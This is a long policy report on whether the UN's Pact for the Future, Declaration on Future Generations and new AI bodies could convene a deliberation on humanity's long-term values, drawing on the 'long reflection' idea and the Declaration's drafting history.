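# Could the UN's Pact for the Future, Declaration on Future Generations and AI bodies convene deliberation on humanity's long-term values?

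## What it would mean to convene a deliberation on humanity's long-term values

Since about 2018, a small group of philosophers has argued that humanity will need a long and careful discussion of what it ultimately wants before it does anything it cannot undo. They have said little about who would convene this discussion. The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945 to keep the peace and help governments act together, is an obvious candidate because its 193 members include nearly every state. In September 2024 its members adopted three linked texts on the future, future generations and digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), and these texts have led to new UN bodies on AI. It is less clear whether these bodies could convene such a discussion.

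"Long-term value deliberation" here means an organised, reasoned and revisable discussion of what humanity should ultimately aim for. Being revisable matters as much as being reasoned, because participants must be able to withdraw a conclusion when someone offers a better argument. Diplomats mostly discuss how to reach goals that governments have already agreed, such as how fast to cut emissions to stay under an agreed limit of warming. Long-term value deliberation would be about the goals themselves, including whether people should settle other planets, or alter their bodies until there is no longer one kind of human being. Few governments have a position on either question.

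### The long reflection

The best-known plan for such a discussion is the long reflection. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher then at Oxford, described it in interviews in 2018. Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, took it up in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which are risks of destroying humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent tyranny. Both men helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

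Ord set out three steps in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then takes as long as it needs to work out the best use of its potential, and only then carries out the plan. Ord compares this to people in a burning building, who put out the fire, install alarms and sprinklers, and then think about what to do with the place. He puts security first because he thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is about one in six, and only people alive now can bring humanity through that danger, whereas a later generation can work out what an ideal world would look like.

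Ord's stated aim is for deliberation to end in a final answer to the question of which future is best. In a passage of *The Precipice* reproduced in *Reading List Preview* (2022), an essay on a personal blog, he allows that this may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or otherwise the one that people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even convergence proves impossible, he would settle for the best conciliation between the remaining views. A note to the passage even imagines rival worldviews dividing the galaxies between them.

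The long reflection would be less of a standstill than its name suggests. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant statements, including several from Ord's endnotes. Ord writes that humanity would not have to finish the process before acting, but would need enough confidence in the broad shape of what it was aiming at before each bold and possibly irreversible step. Work and progress in most fields would continue, much as they did during the Renaissance. For the riskiest options, he suggests constitutional devices such as delays and large supermajorities.

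Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill argues that people today are probably making moral mistakes just as large without seeing them, so it would be wise to wait, keeping options open and gathering moral knowledge before spreading present values to other star systems. He also hopes that people who disagree about the purpose of civilisation might still agree to find out more first, and could then cooperate on that.

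The proposed time spans vary enormously. Ord guesses at centuries or more. In one of the 2018 interviews MacAskill spoke of ten thousand years, with perhaps ten billion people working on the question, and in the other he spoke of perhaps a million years. The EA Forum Wiki, the effective altruism community's encyclopedia, lists further guesses in between in its entry *Long reflection*. MacAskill defends the large numbers by comparing civilisation, which may have billions of years ahead of it, to a person who should think for a while before choosing a career. (Ten thousand years out of one billion is the same share as seven hours out of a life of eighty years.) This comparison is a reason to think humanity has the time, but it can't be used to estimate how much time moral inquiry needs.

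Even the shortest of these spans is longer than the UN's eighty-one-year history, so a UN body could at most hold an early round of deliberation or set up some of the institutions and procedures for later ones. Ord places the long reflection after existential security, which nobody supposes humanity has reached, but he does not rule out starting early. He told Wiblin and colleagues that philosophers and writers have already begun the conversation, and that the quietest time to hold it may be before anyone can act on the answers. He adds in an endnote that some ethical questions about the long-term future may be even more urgent than security, and that people should look for these now. The wiki entry records critics' objection that making humanity safe would itself require large irreversible choices, for example about world government, which the reflection was supposed to inform.

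### Who would call it

None of these accounts includes a convener. Ord's reasoning shows why this gap is easy to miss. He asks what humanity would do if it were a "group agent", coordinating and acting together as one person does. A single person can think something over without a convener, but two hundred governments and eight billion people need one.

When Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether the reflection would in practice just look like politics, Ord granted that this was a real challenge. His standard is a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not just the point at which today's powers happen to stop fighting, and he thought present political debate fell far below it. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, also in 2020, he described a public conversation that people could join if they wished while others got on with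 their lives. It would cover questions such as whether humanity should have one unified future or many different ones, and whether separate civilisations would need a constitution to keep them from war. He did not say who would open the conversation or keep its records.

MacAskill has acknowledged that the design is unfinished. In 2018 he called how to set up the reflection an important question and hoped that others would work on it. He considered one scheme without a common discussion, in which each of ten billion people would get an equal share of the universe and be free to trade. He then doubted it because, if there is a correct moral answer, many of the owners might miss it. Somebody would also have to hand out the shares and enforce them.

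Readers quickly saw the difficulty. *Reading List Preview* focuses on the word "we" in Ord's text and the worry that people who enjoy reflecting would end up deciding for those who do not. A commenter called Sanjay asked under MichaelA's collection how everyone would come to take part, and what would stop someone from taking an irreversible step alone in the meantime. Sanjay supposed that a totalitarian world government might manage it, but assumed nobody intended that. MichaelA answered that not everyone need take part, and that nobody had a detailed answer to the second question.

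Two later proposals come closer to naming an institution. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, listed the UN and its Charter, the United States Constitution and several treaties as designs to learn from, and asked how long each had taken to create, to judge when work on the reflection's institutions must begin. Aldred also suggested that bodies created to reduce catastrophic risk from AI might quite naturally develop into supports for a democratic process of reflection. The UN's new AI bodies test very nearly this hypothesis, which a reading list cannot do.

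The other proposal is MacAskill's own. In January 2026, Forethought, the research organisation where he is now a senior research fellow, published his plan for a global convention on the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. Once a panel of experts confirmed that a defined threshold had been crossed, the United States would pause frontier AI development for one month and convene the convention during the pause. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to draft treaties. This plan does name a convener, a single government that would host the talks because it leads in the technology. But a month of treaty drafting is far from a long reflection. MacAskill now calls his wider goal viatopia, which *Why viatopia is important* quotes him as defining as "a state of the world where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". The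 definition doesn't specify which institutions would do the guiding.

### Why "later" needs someone to begin

The lack of a convener matters because advanced AI could speed up change. If the world changed slowly, institutions could develop over centuries and one of them would eventually take on the task. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, and that people cannot always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems. They include value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one set of values, among these problems.

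Lock-in could happen without any discussion. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) describe a very powerful AI system that keeps its initial goals for the long term. Whoever writes those goals decides what humanity should value, possibly without noticing. They conclude that good institutions and values must already be in place when those goals are set. They also point out that institutions tend to persist simply because they work, and that earlier institutions shape which later ones are possible. If they are right, a forum set up in the 2020s for a modest purpose could later matter a good deal, or could get in the way of a better one.

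AI might also shorten the reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI-assisted thinking could achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. Stefan Torges, also writing for Forethought, in November 2026, is less sure: "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." Either way, faster thinking does not speed up diplomacy. The AI dialogue that grew out of the UN summit of September 2024 first met twenty-two months later, and it is only an annual conference with no power to decide anything. If the decisive period lasts only a few years and governments start negotiating a forum when it begins, the forum may first meet after the choices have been made.

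In 2018 MacAskill considered whether people could instead solve the problem of controlling AI, then tell AI systems to find out what is right and do it. He called the idea reckless, though he was sympathetic to the view that moral questions have true answers. He preferred that AI systems offer arguments while humans make the judgements, at least at first, and that humans hand over that role only gradually, if at all. This arrangement still requires some body of people able to weigh the arguments. As recently as 2025 MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he had no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

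The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whose 2018 essay MichaelA quotes at length, has a sharper objection to deferral. He argues that leaving moral philosophy to our descendants works well if careful and well-meaning people are in charge by then, but in that future most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided. The futures to worry about are those in which events pass a point of no return before then. Gloor was discussing which kinds of altruistic work to prioritize, but his argument also applies here, because the option to decide later is valuable only to the extent that somebody is likely to be able to use it.

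A convener must be able to bring the relevant parties into one room and keep them there, and it must have some right to ask them. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a Crooked Timber blog post criticizing the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book, accuses him and his movement of claiming the authority of humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. A body that answers to 193 governments is less open to that charge, though some of those governments don't have their own people's consent either. The economist Robin Hanson also warns in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power strong enough to promote a long reflection could produce the lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

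### Convening, coordination, assessment, advocacy

International bodies do several kinds of work that outsiders easily mistake for deliberation about values. Four functions need to stay apart.

Convening means bringing parties together to deliberate. In 2016, for example, the Irish parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public and a chair. They spent several weekends hearing arguments about the country's constitutional ban on abortion, discussed them in small groups, and then voted on recommendations that nobody had fixed beforehand.

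Coordination means making policies fit together. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, for example, maintains common standards so that an aircraft from one country can land safely in another. Its member states already agree that they want safe flights, and their experts work out the details.

Assessment means summarising evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, reviews thousands of climate studies and reports what they jointly support. It follows a rule of being policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, so its reports may inform a government's choice but do not recommend one.

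Advocacy means speaking up for an interest. Ord suggested to Fitch that seats in the United States Senate or the British House of Lords might go to ombudspersons for future generations. These officials would assume that the interests of people not yet born count, and would argue for them.

One institution may do several of these things, and good deliberation draws on assessment, advocacy and coordination. The Irish assembly, for example, heard expert witnesses and campaigners. But assessors would break their own rule if they told governments what to want, advocates would do their job poorly if they were ready to abandon their clients, and coordinators need a shared goal before they can begin. An excellent record in any of these three roles is therefore weak evidence that a body could convene a discussion in which the goals themselves are open.

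### How the UN makes and limits such bodies

Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly acts through numbered written decisions called resolutions. Resolution 79/1, for example, is the first of the seventy-ninth annual session. The Secretary-General heads the UN's permanent staff, the Secretariat, and carries out what the member states decide. He can also make his own proposals, but those that require new posts or new money generally need the Assembly's agreement.

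A mandate is the task and powers that a UN body or official receives from a resolution or from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Officials read mandates closely because governments object when a body exceeds its mandate. Whether a UN forum may discuss what humanity should value therefore depends first on the few lines of text that set out its mandate.

Diplomats usually negotiate those lines until no state objects, and the Assembly then adopts the resolution by consensus, without a vote. This gives the text wide support, but it also favours wording that governments with opposed views can interpret differently, and it gives a determined minority considerable influence over the text. The Charter does not require consensus. Any state can ask for a vote, and the resolution then needs a majority to pass, or two thirds on important questions.

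Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations that do not legally bind states. Governments may ignore them, with some damage to their reputation. Within the UN, the Assembly has real authority because it approves the budget, creates subsidiary bodies and instructs the Secretary-General. It could therefore set up, staff and fund a deliberation on long-term values, but it could not oblige any government to act on the outcome.

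At the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future (the Pact) as resolution 79/1, with two annexes: the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), whose fifth objective concerns AI, and the Declaration on Future Generations (the Declaration). The Secretary-General had proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations (the Envoy), a post that is now on hold. In August 2025 the Assembly followed up the Compact with resolution 79/325, which created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting first held in July 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), which has forty members.

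### Five questions for every case

The five questions below are this report's own test of whether a body could convene a deliberation on long-term values. Neither the philosophers nor the UN texts provide one, and another author might well choose different questions.

1. Does the text let the body take up what humanity should value? An express invitation would settle the matter. Often there will be only a broad phrase that a willing chair could stretch and an unwilling government could contest.

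2. Whom can it bring together? States are the UN's members, but Ord and MacAskill have all of humanity in mind. It matters whether ordinary citizens, religious communities and AI companies can take part, and whether anyone speaks for people who do not yet exist.

3. Does its method allow people to exchange reasons and revise their views? A day of prepared three-minute statements lets delegates announce positions. It gives nobody the chance to answer an argument, still less to concede one.

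4. Does it have the time, staff and money? Deliberation is slow, and somebody has to prepare papers, translate them and bring the participants back for another round. The UN has meanwhile been cutting costs under UN80, the reform process that it launched in 2025.

5. Must anyone respond to the result? Since the Assembly cannot bind governments, obedience is too much to ask. A duty to reply is a fair requirement: some named body has to consider the conclusions and say in public what it accepts, what it rejects and why.

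The answers will seldom be a simple yes or no, and each problem has a different remedy. If the mandate is too narrow, the Assembly would have to negotiate and pass a new resolution. A poor method is easier to fix, because the people who run a meeting can often change its format themselves. If money is short, it may come from a few donors, who will then have some say over what the body discusses.

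## The Pact for the Future and the Declaration on Future Generations

Of the three texts that governments adopted in September 2024, only the Declaration is about the long term itself. If governments had wanted the UN to discuss what humanity should ultimately aim for, they would most likely have put the instruction there, but the Declaration contains none. An early draft proposed a forum where governments could update, every few years, their view of what living people owe to those not yet born, but negotiators dropped the proposal.

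### From *Our Common Agenda* to a draft declaration

In September 2020, at the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, heads of state and government made twelve commitments and asked Secretary-General António Guterres how to carry them out. He responded with *Our Common Agenda*, which he presented to the General Assembly on 10 September 2021 (IISD, 2021). Besides a declaration and an envoy, he proposed a Futures Lab to predict the long-term effects of policies. He also proposed a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that once supervised territories on their way to self-government and has been idle since 1994. According to *Secretary-General Unveils Vision for Future-Oriented UN*, by IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, governments would have used the council as a platform for the interests of succeeding generations.

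*Our Common Agenda* (United Nations, 2021) touches on the settlement of other worlds, one of the questions that a long-term value deliberation would have to take up. It notes that existing rules give only general guidance on permanently settling celestial bodies. Guterres suggested that governments and other leading space actors hold a dialogue to seek agreement on the "peaceful, secure and sustainable use" of outer space, including rules for traffic and against weapons. The proposed agenda did not include whether people should settle other worlds at all.

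In March 2023 Guterres set out his proposals on future generations in the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), a brief for the governments preparing the summit. He asked for an envoy, better use of foresight and data, a declaration defining duties to future generations, and an intergovernmental forum to follow it up. UN News' *Guterres bids to ‘breathe new life’ into our global future* (2023) reported that the forum would be a Commission on Future Generations under the General Assembly. The commission would have had members, an agenda and meetings, which are much of what a convener needs, but governments did not create it.

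One passage of the brief expresses an idea close to the long reflection. Guterres writes that future people cannot tell anyone what they need or think, and that "there is a great deal about them that we cannot presume to know". He concludes that people alive today should preserve future people's ability to enjoy human rights and to determine their own needs. MacAskill also wants to keep options open, but he wants people to use the long reflection to find out which option is best, while Guterres leaves that to later generations.

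### The objection from the present

Developing countries were persistent critics. The Group of 77, a coalition of 134 of them, normally speaks together with China. At a consultation in July 2022, it argued that most future people will live in the global South, so the South's priorities should form the basis of the declaration (Group of 77, 2022). Guterres's brief supports the premise with demographers' projection of more than ten billion births before 2100, mostly in countries that now have low or middle incomes. The Group wanted finance, technology on concessional terms and help building capacity. It also wanted governments to carry out the 2030 Agenda they had already agreed on, with its 17 Sustainable Development Goals and 169 targets, instead of renegotiating it.

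In September 2022 Fiji and the Netherlands, which were leading the consultations, circulated an outline. The Group of 77 was "extremely disappointed" with it. The Group found nothing in it about ending poverty and hunger, and insisted that sustainable development depends on eradicating poverty, not on human rights. It asked for the whole section on institutions to be deleted, including the envoy, guardians and ombudspersons for future generations, and a repurposed Trusteeship Council. It also objected to terms such as "planetary well-being" because governments had never agreed what they meant. Such caution is normal in a text for heads of state, but the same rule would severely restrict a discussion of long-term values, since people would have to agree on what an idea meant before anyone could raise it.

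Ten months later, the Group of 77 (2023) was still asking how a separate declaration would relate to the Pact, and it warned that overlapping negotiations could overburden small delegations.

Guterres replied in his brief that there is no trade-off between the needs of the present and those of the future, and that the first thing to do for future generations is to keep the promises already made to people alive today. Practitioners were less confident at two roundtables that the Stimson Center, an American think tank, held with Britain's UN mission in October 2024, one mainly for diplomats and one for UN staff and civil society. According to the center's summary, *Generating Impact with the Declaration on Future Generations*, when budgets seem to force a choice between today and tomorrow, "today always takes priority".

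Guterres has a good case for measures such as pandemic preparedness, which protect both the living and the unborn. A deliberation on humanity's ultimate aims is harder to defend on those grounds, because it would use diplomats' time and the UN's money without feeding anyone this decade. The Group's objection is therefore stronger against such a deliberation than against the Declaration that governments eventually adopted, much of which is development policy.

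### The vote on 22 September 2024

In 2022, the General Assembly's resolution 76/307 required governments to agree the Pact "in advance by consensus", but on the morning of the summit they had no consensus. The UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), the verbatim record of the session, opens with the Russian delegate, Vershinin, introducing an amendment on behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua. He based it on Article 2(7) of the Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The amendment also called for less duplication of work.

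The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico seconded the motion. It said that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations, and that Mexico too would have liked changes but accepted the text as the best possible result. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, answered that delegations had raised the amendment's substance but others had ignored it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. China abstained, as did Pakistan and Cuba, whose diplomats had delivered the Group of 77's statements on the declaration. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. The UN's press account, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, gives the same figures.

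The 143 governments voted not to take up a late amendment, which shows that they would not let a few governments reopen a finished text, but not that they care little about domestic jurisdiction. That principle would return in any discussion of long-term values, because many governments regard religion, family life and education as their own business. Vershinin also stated for the record that the Pact does not automatically create new mandates and is "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that".

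### What governments agreed

The Pact lists 56 actions on development, peace and security, science and technology, youth and future generations, and the reform of global institutions. *Back to the Future?*, a legal commentary on the summit, counts 147 uses of "sustainable development" in the Pact and its annexes. It interprets the "future" in the summit's title as mainly a new consensus on how to solve current and coming problems together.

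The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) has a preamble and thirty-two numbered paragraphs: ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. The principles cover peace, human rights, prosperity, solidarity between generations, the environment, technology, gender equality, disability, racism and the multilateral system. The commitments cover many of the same subjects and add population change, migration, education and health. In the actions, governments promise to use foresight and data, look beyond gross domestic product, prepare for shocks, coordinate their ministries and cooperate with groups outside government. They also say how the UN should help.

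The preamble defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". *Back to the Future?* welcomes this clarity, because lawyers have sometimes counted today's children as a future generation. The definition has no end date, so it covers people born in a million years as well as those born next year. It also covers only those who will inherit this planet, which would exclude a person born on Mars, though the delegates probably did not have that case in mind.

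The assumption that future generations "will" inherit the planet is optimistic. The Declaration never mentions extinction, although Guterres's brief mentions extinction-level threats. Governments promise only to prepare for "future global shocks, crises and challenges". The adopted text also omits a phrase from the August 2024 draft about seeking a world without nuclear weapons.

Throughout the Declaration, governments undertake to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations, and in the preamble they call investing in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law "the most effective way" to do so. For a would-be convener, this preamble sentence is the most important in the Declaration. It is defensible, since almost any good future needs peace and working law, and governments can agree on those without settling deeper questions. Ord also puts security before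 reflection, but he leaves open what humanity should aim for, whereas governments here treat that question as answered and leave themselves only the means to discuss. The word "value" occurs once in the Declaration, in a clause about returning cultural property to its countries of origin.

Four paragraphs come closer to deliberation. In paragraph 4, governments make "intergenerational dialogue" a guiding principle, alongside solidarity, social cohesion and the role of families. The preamble lists children, youth and older persons as participants, all of whom are alive now. The dialogue is meant to support future prosperity, and it has no convener, place or date.

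In paragraph 15, states pledge to foster intercultural and interreligious dialogue. This looks like a natural opening for deliberation on long-term values, since people have done much of their thinking about what life is for within religious and cultural traditions, but the only form of dialogue the paragraph describes is cooperation on the return of museum pieces, manuscripts and other cultural objects.

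The broadest wording is in paragraph 29, under which governments will work with civil society, academia, scientists, technologists and the private sector to "develop innovative, long-term and forward-thinking ideas". A meeting on humanity's ultimate aims could fit that description, but the ideas must serve to safeguard needs and interests, and nobody has to organise such a meeting.

Under paragraph 30, the UN is to support states "upon their request" with foresight, planning and advice on how policies may affect later generations. A government could perhaps use this paragraph to ask for help with a national discussion of long-term aims, but the UN could not use it to start one.

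### What the drafts had contained

Jamaica and the Netherlands led the final negotiations. They circulated the *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* on 26 March 2024, followed by three revisions: *REV1* on 31 May, *REV2* on 2 July and *REV3* on 13 August. The table compares these drafts with the text the Assembly adopted in September.

| | March | May | July | August | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
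| Thriving in prosperity | "Rights" of future generations | "Ability" | "Opportunity" | "Opportunity" | "Opportunity" |
| Health | "Rights" of future generations | The "same right" for future generations | "Right of future generations" | A general right | A general right |
| Indigenous Peoples in decision-making | "Full, equal and meaningful participation" | The same, "at all levels" | "Full, equal and meaningful participation" | "Opportunities for participation" | A right to participate in matters that would affect their rights |
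| UN support for states | No request needed | No request needed | On request | On request | On request |
| Follow-up meetings (optional until August) | Annual forum or high-level meeting, with a review every five years | As in March | High-level meeting every five years | One meeting, in the session that opens in 2028 | As in August |

The disappearance of rights has drawn the most attention from lawyers. According to *Back to the Future?*, some authoritarian governments, backed by the Group of 77, pushed for language about sustainable development in place of human rights, while European Union members wanted more about rights. The commentary describes the outcome as regrettable but consistent with existing law. The European Court of Human Rights, for instance, recently ruled on Switzerland's climate policy without relying on any rights of future generations.

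Courts could have enforced a right, but its loss matters less for a deliberation on values. The phrase "needs and interests" may even leave more room for deliberation, since somebody still has to ask what those needs are.

A smaller change bears more directly on that question. In the March draft, governments promised to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs". From May onwards, they instead promised to build "a more prosperous foundation" for future generations. The earlier wording left future generations to work out their own needs, while the new wording presupposes that they will want prosperity. The earlier idea has not disappeared altogether, because it is the standard definition of sustainable development, a term used throughout the Declaration.

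Negotiators added dialogue between generations and the role of families as a commitment in May and made them a guiding principle in July, when they also added interreligious dialogue. But by September they had removed the stated purpose of dialogue between cultures, which in July was "to ensure mutual understanding, tolerance and inclusion". They also narrowed the preamble's tribute to traditions that care for future generations, which referred to "many" cultural and religious practices in March but only to "some cultures and religions" from August.

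The wording on participation became stronger for some groups and weaker for others as the drafts changed. Between August and September, the wording on women's part in decision-making became stronger, and Indigenous Peoples regained a right to participate, which the August draft had reduced to opportunities, but only in matters affecting their own rights. For persons with disabilities, "full and equal participation" in all decision-making became an "opportunity" to be actively involved. The March draft called for dialogue with the young and the old "in our decision-making"; in the final text, governments recognise the need for this dialogue "to be taken into consideration".

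The forum is the most important loss for anyone hoping the UN will convene a deliberation. In March it was one of several options in brackets, alongside a standing agenda item, an annual report and the appointment of the Envoy. States would have met to "reaffirm and update the responsibility of present generations" to later ones, creating "a living compact between past, present, and future". They would have discussed duties rather than ultimate aims, but because the mandate included "update", governments could have changed the text if they found they had misunderstood their duties. By July the subject of the review had narrowed from the Declaration to "the implementation of this Declaration", and in August the series of meetings was reduced to one. *Back to the Future?* reports that many states were reluctant to create a permanent institution, citing its funding and structure.

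### Implementation since the summit

Jamaica and the Netherlands later convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations, an informal coalition of governments that want the Declaration implemented. Together with Kenya, they have also hosted a Dialogue Series on the Declaration. *Stories of Global Action for Future Generations*, by Arakkal, West and colleagues, updates a handbook on carrying out the duties already agreed in the Declaration.

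The United Nations tracks the Pact's implementation on a public website that has a page for each provision it follows. The menu lists four pages for the Declaration, on paragraph 30, paragraph 31 and two parts of paragraph 32. The paragraphs on dialogue and on long-term ideas have no page. The Secretariat has no milestone for such dialogues, though some governments, as the main addressees, may be holding them at home.

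The United Nations' *Paragraph 30* sets out three milestones for the support that states may request. Officials were to map the UN's existing capacities by the end of 2025, and to start a training plan and technical cooperation with interested states by March 2026. The page listed the mapping and training plan as in progress and the technical cooperation as not started. The mapping comes with a "visioning" exercise, limited to where the UN aims to be on this one paragraph by 2028.

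Paragraph 31 concerns the UN's own working culture. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* describes a planned network of focal points, officials in each part of the UN who would promote attention to future generations, with a first meeting in early 2026. Later that year, Daniella Tilbury still called the network "incoming". In *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026), she considers the UN Futures Lab Network, which predates the Declaration and trains staff in foresight, well suited to much of this work. She also reports that the President of the General Assembly convened an informal meeting on 14 July 2026 to review progress on the whole Pact, and that the meeting reaffirmed the plan for a review in 2028.

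Tilbury was Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations and now advises the European Commission on education, so she is a well-informed advocate. She describes the Declaration as the first intergovernmental agreement to formally enshrine the interests of people not yet born. That is hard to accept given Guterres's brief, which records that the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and that nearly 400 General Assembly resolutions had mentioned future generations by 2023. She is more convincing in her larger argument that it is easier to agree on a principle than to give somebody the staff and money to apply it, and the Envoy's post remains on hold.

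UN officials have agreed on values of a kind among themselves. In March 2023, an inter-agency committee approved eight common principles on future generations, according to the International Environment Forum. *Common Principles on Future Generations*, a page from the intergovernmental cultural heritage body ICCROM, says one key goal was to "agree a set of common values across the United Nations system" for use in planning, advice and programmes. Each agency decides how to apply the principles. They are useful for coordination, but they were meant to guide the UN's own organisations, and the public had no part in approving them.

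Tilbury contrasts the UN's slow progress with progress in the European Union. On 4 March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness as the EU's contribution to the Pact. The Commission will use foresight and impact assessments in its policymaking. It will also add its existing "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people, to its formal rules for making law. The strategy also covers jobs, housing and healthcare, wealth and inheritance taxes, and regions in decline. The Commission plans an index of fairness between generations and a progress report in early 2028.

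A named commissioner, Glenn Micallef, is responsible for the strategy, which the UN cannot match. The strategy also starts from a question about values, namely whether today's decisions are fair to the people who will live with the consequences. But its most concrete measures help young people, who are not a future generation under the Declaration's definition. Guterres's brief makes the same distinction and adds that young people should not have to bear the burden of speaking for their descendants. Moreover, an index can track inequality between generations only after someone has decided which inequalities are unfair.

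### The five questions applied

The Declaration does not invite anyone to discuss what humanity should value. A chair who wanted that discussion could cite the "forward-thinking ideas" of paragraph 29, but a government that opposed it could cite the preamble's statement of what already works best, or Vershinin's view that the Pact creates no mandates. In paragraph 32 governments recognise an "advisory and advocacy role" for the UN. They decide to convene only the review meeting.

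The UN can bring a wide range of participants together. More than 130 heads of state and government came to the summit, along with UN agencies, companies, academics and campaigners. However, Russia had announced that it would dissociate itself from the consensus on the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN's work, so these organisations could be excluded from a more sensitive discussion. The list of partners in paragraph 29 does not include religious bodies, and nobody yet has the job of representing future generations.

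The method is a serious weakness. On the summit's first day, after the vote, speakers from more than seventy countries took turns at the podium. Monicah Malith, a young refugee from South Sudan, asked that future deliberations be "revolutions of thoughts" and not "rehearsed platitudes". The drafting came closer to an exchange, since the text changed repeatedly in response to objections, but a delegation can agree to remove a word that offends somebody without being persuaded. Vershinin complained that delegations never sat down to negotiate the Pact paragraph by paragraph, while Mexico's delegate recalled many rounds of talks. Towards the end the organisers used a silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless a delegation objects before a deadline, so a government can agree without giving any reasons.

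The Declaration has no secretariat or budget of its own. A UN official told the Assembly just before it adopted the Declaration that the implementation report would need extra money in 2028. He could not estimate the cost of the review meeting, because governments had not decided how it would work.

That meeting is also the only time anyone must respond. The Secretary-General has to report on implementation, and governments will review it and describe what they have done. Governments would have no duty to reply if a citizens' assembly, a council of religious leaders or a group of philosophers sent them conclusions about humanity's long-term aims.

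## The proposed Special Envoy for Future Generations

When governments adopted the Declaration, nobody at the UN had the job of speaking for people not yet born. Guterres wanted to appoint an Envoy who would mainly be an advocate, but would also do some coordinating within the UN system and play a small part in bringing together officials with similar posts in their own countries. A group at Oxford wanted a standing forum to work alongside the Envoy. That forum would have come closer to deliberating on long-term values, but neither it nor the Envoy's post exists.

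### What the Envoy was to do

In 2013 Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, gave governments a list of ways to represent future generations at the UN, including a high commissioner or special envoy. According to the United Nations brief of March 2023, only one of his options, coordination among UN agencies, made any progress. In that brief Guterres announced that he intended to appoint an envoy "as a first step". The Envoy "would not be operational", meaning the office would run no programmes of its own, and would have five tasks.

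UN officials later wrote terms of reference for the post. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an open letter from September 2025, lists three tasks from those terms. The School of International Futures (SOIF), a British non-profit that campaigns for the appointment, organised the letter. The table sorts all eight tasks by the four functions.

| Task | Origin | Main function |
|---|---|---|
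| Represent future generations across the UN and in negotiations | 2023 brief | Advocacy |
| Advise on how policies may affect later generations, using research | 2023 brief | Assessment and advocacy |
| Help national and local institutions for future generations share lessons | 2023 brief | Coordination, with some convening |
| Serve as a contact point for states that ask for help, and direct resources to them | 2023 brief | Coordination |
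| Encourage long-term thinking and foresight within the UN | 2023 brief | Coordination |
| Help states apply the Declaration | Terms of reference | Coordination |
| Connect the Declaration with intergovernmental work on critical global issues | Terms of reference | Advocacy |
| Help the UN system put the Declaration into practice | Terms of reference | Coordination |

Some of these tasks are hard to classify. The Envoy would give recommendations as well as evidence when advising on policies, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is not allowed to make recommendations. Taking the Declaration into intergovernmental talks is closer to participating than convening, because the governments would already be meeting, about debt or climate for example, and the Envoy would join them to argue a case.

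In the table, the Envoy would convene only institutions that already work for future generations, such as national commissioners and parliamentary committees, and these would mostly compare methods. Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva (2024), in *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations*, a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, gave this role more weight. They wanted the Envoy to convene such institutions "to examine questions of shared interests" and to work on common projects. An ambitious Envoy could have put humanity's long-term aims on that agenda. The brief also proposed that the Envoy publish regular reviews of how well governments were implementing the Declaration, and report where important UN decisions neglected future generations. Governments under review might be slow to accept the same person as a neutral chair.

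### What it means to "take note"

In his 2023 brief, Guterres suggested that the Declaration endorse the appointment of an Envoy and invite the Envoy to report regularly to the General Assembly. Governments did neither, and in paragraph 32(a) they only "take note" of his proposal to appoint an Envoy "to support the implementation of this Declaration".

The phrase has a settled meaning at the UN. The draft decision in the UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) reiterates that both are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The Assembly adopted it as decision 55/488 on 7 September 2001, according to its catalogue.

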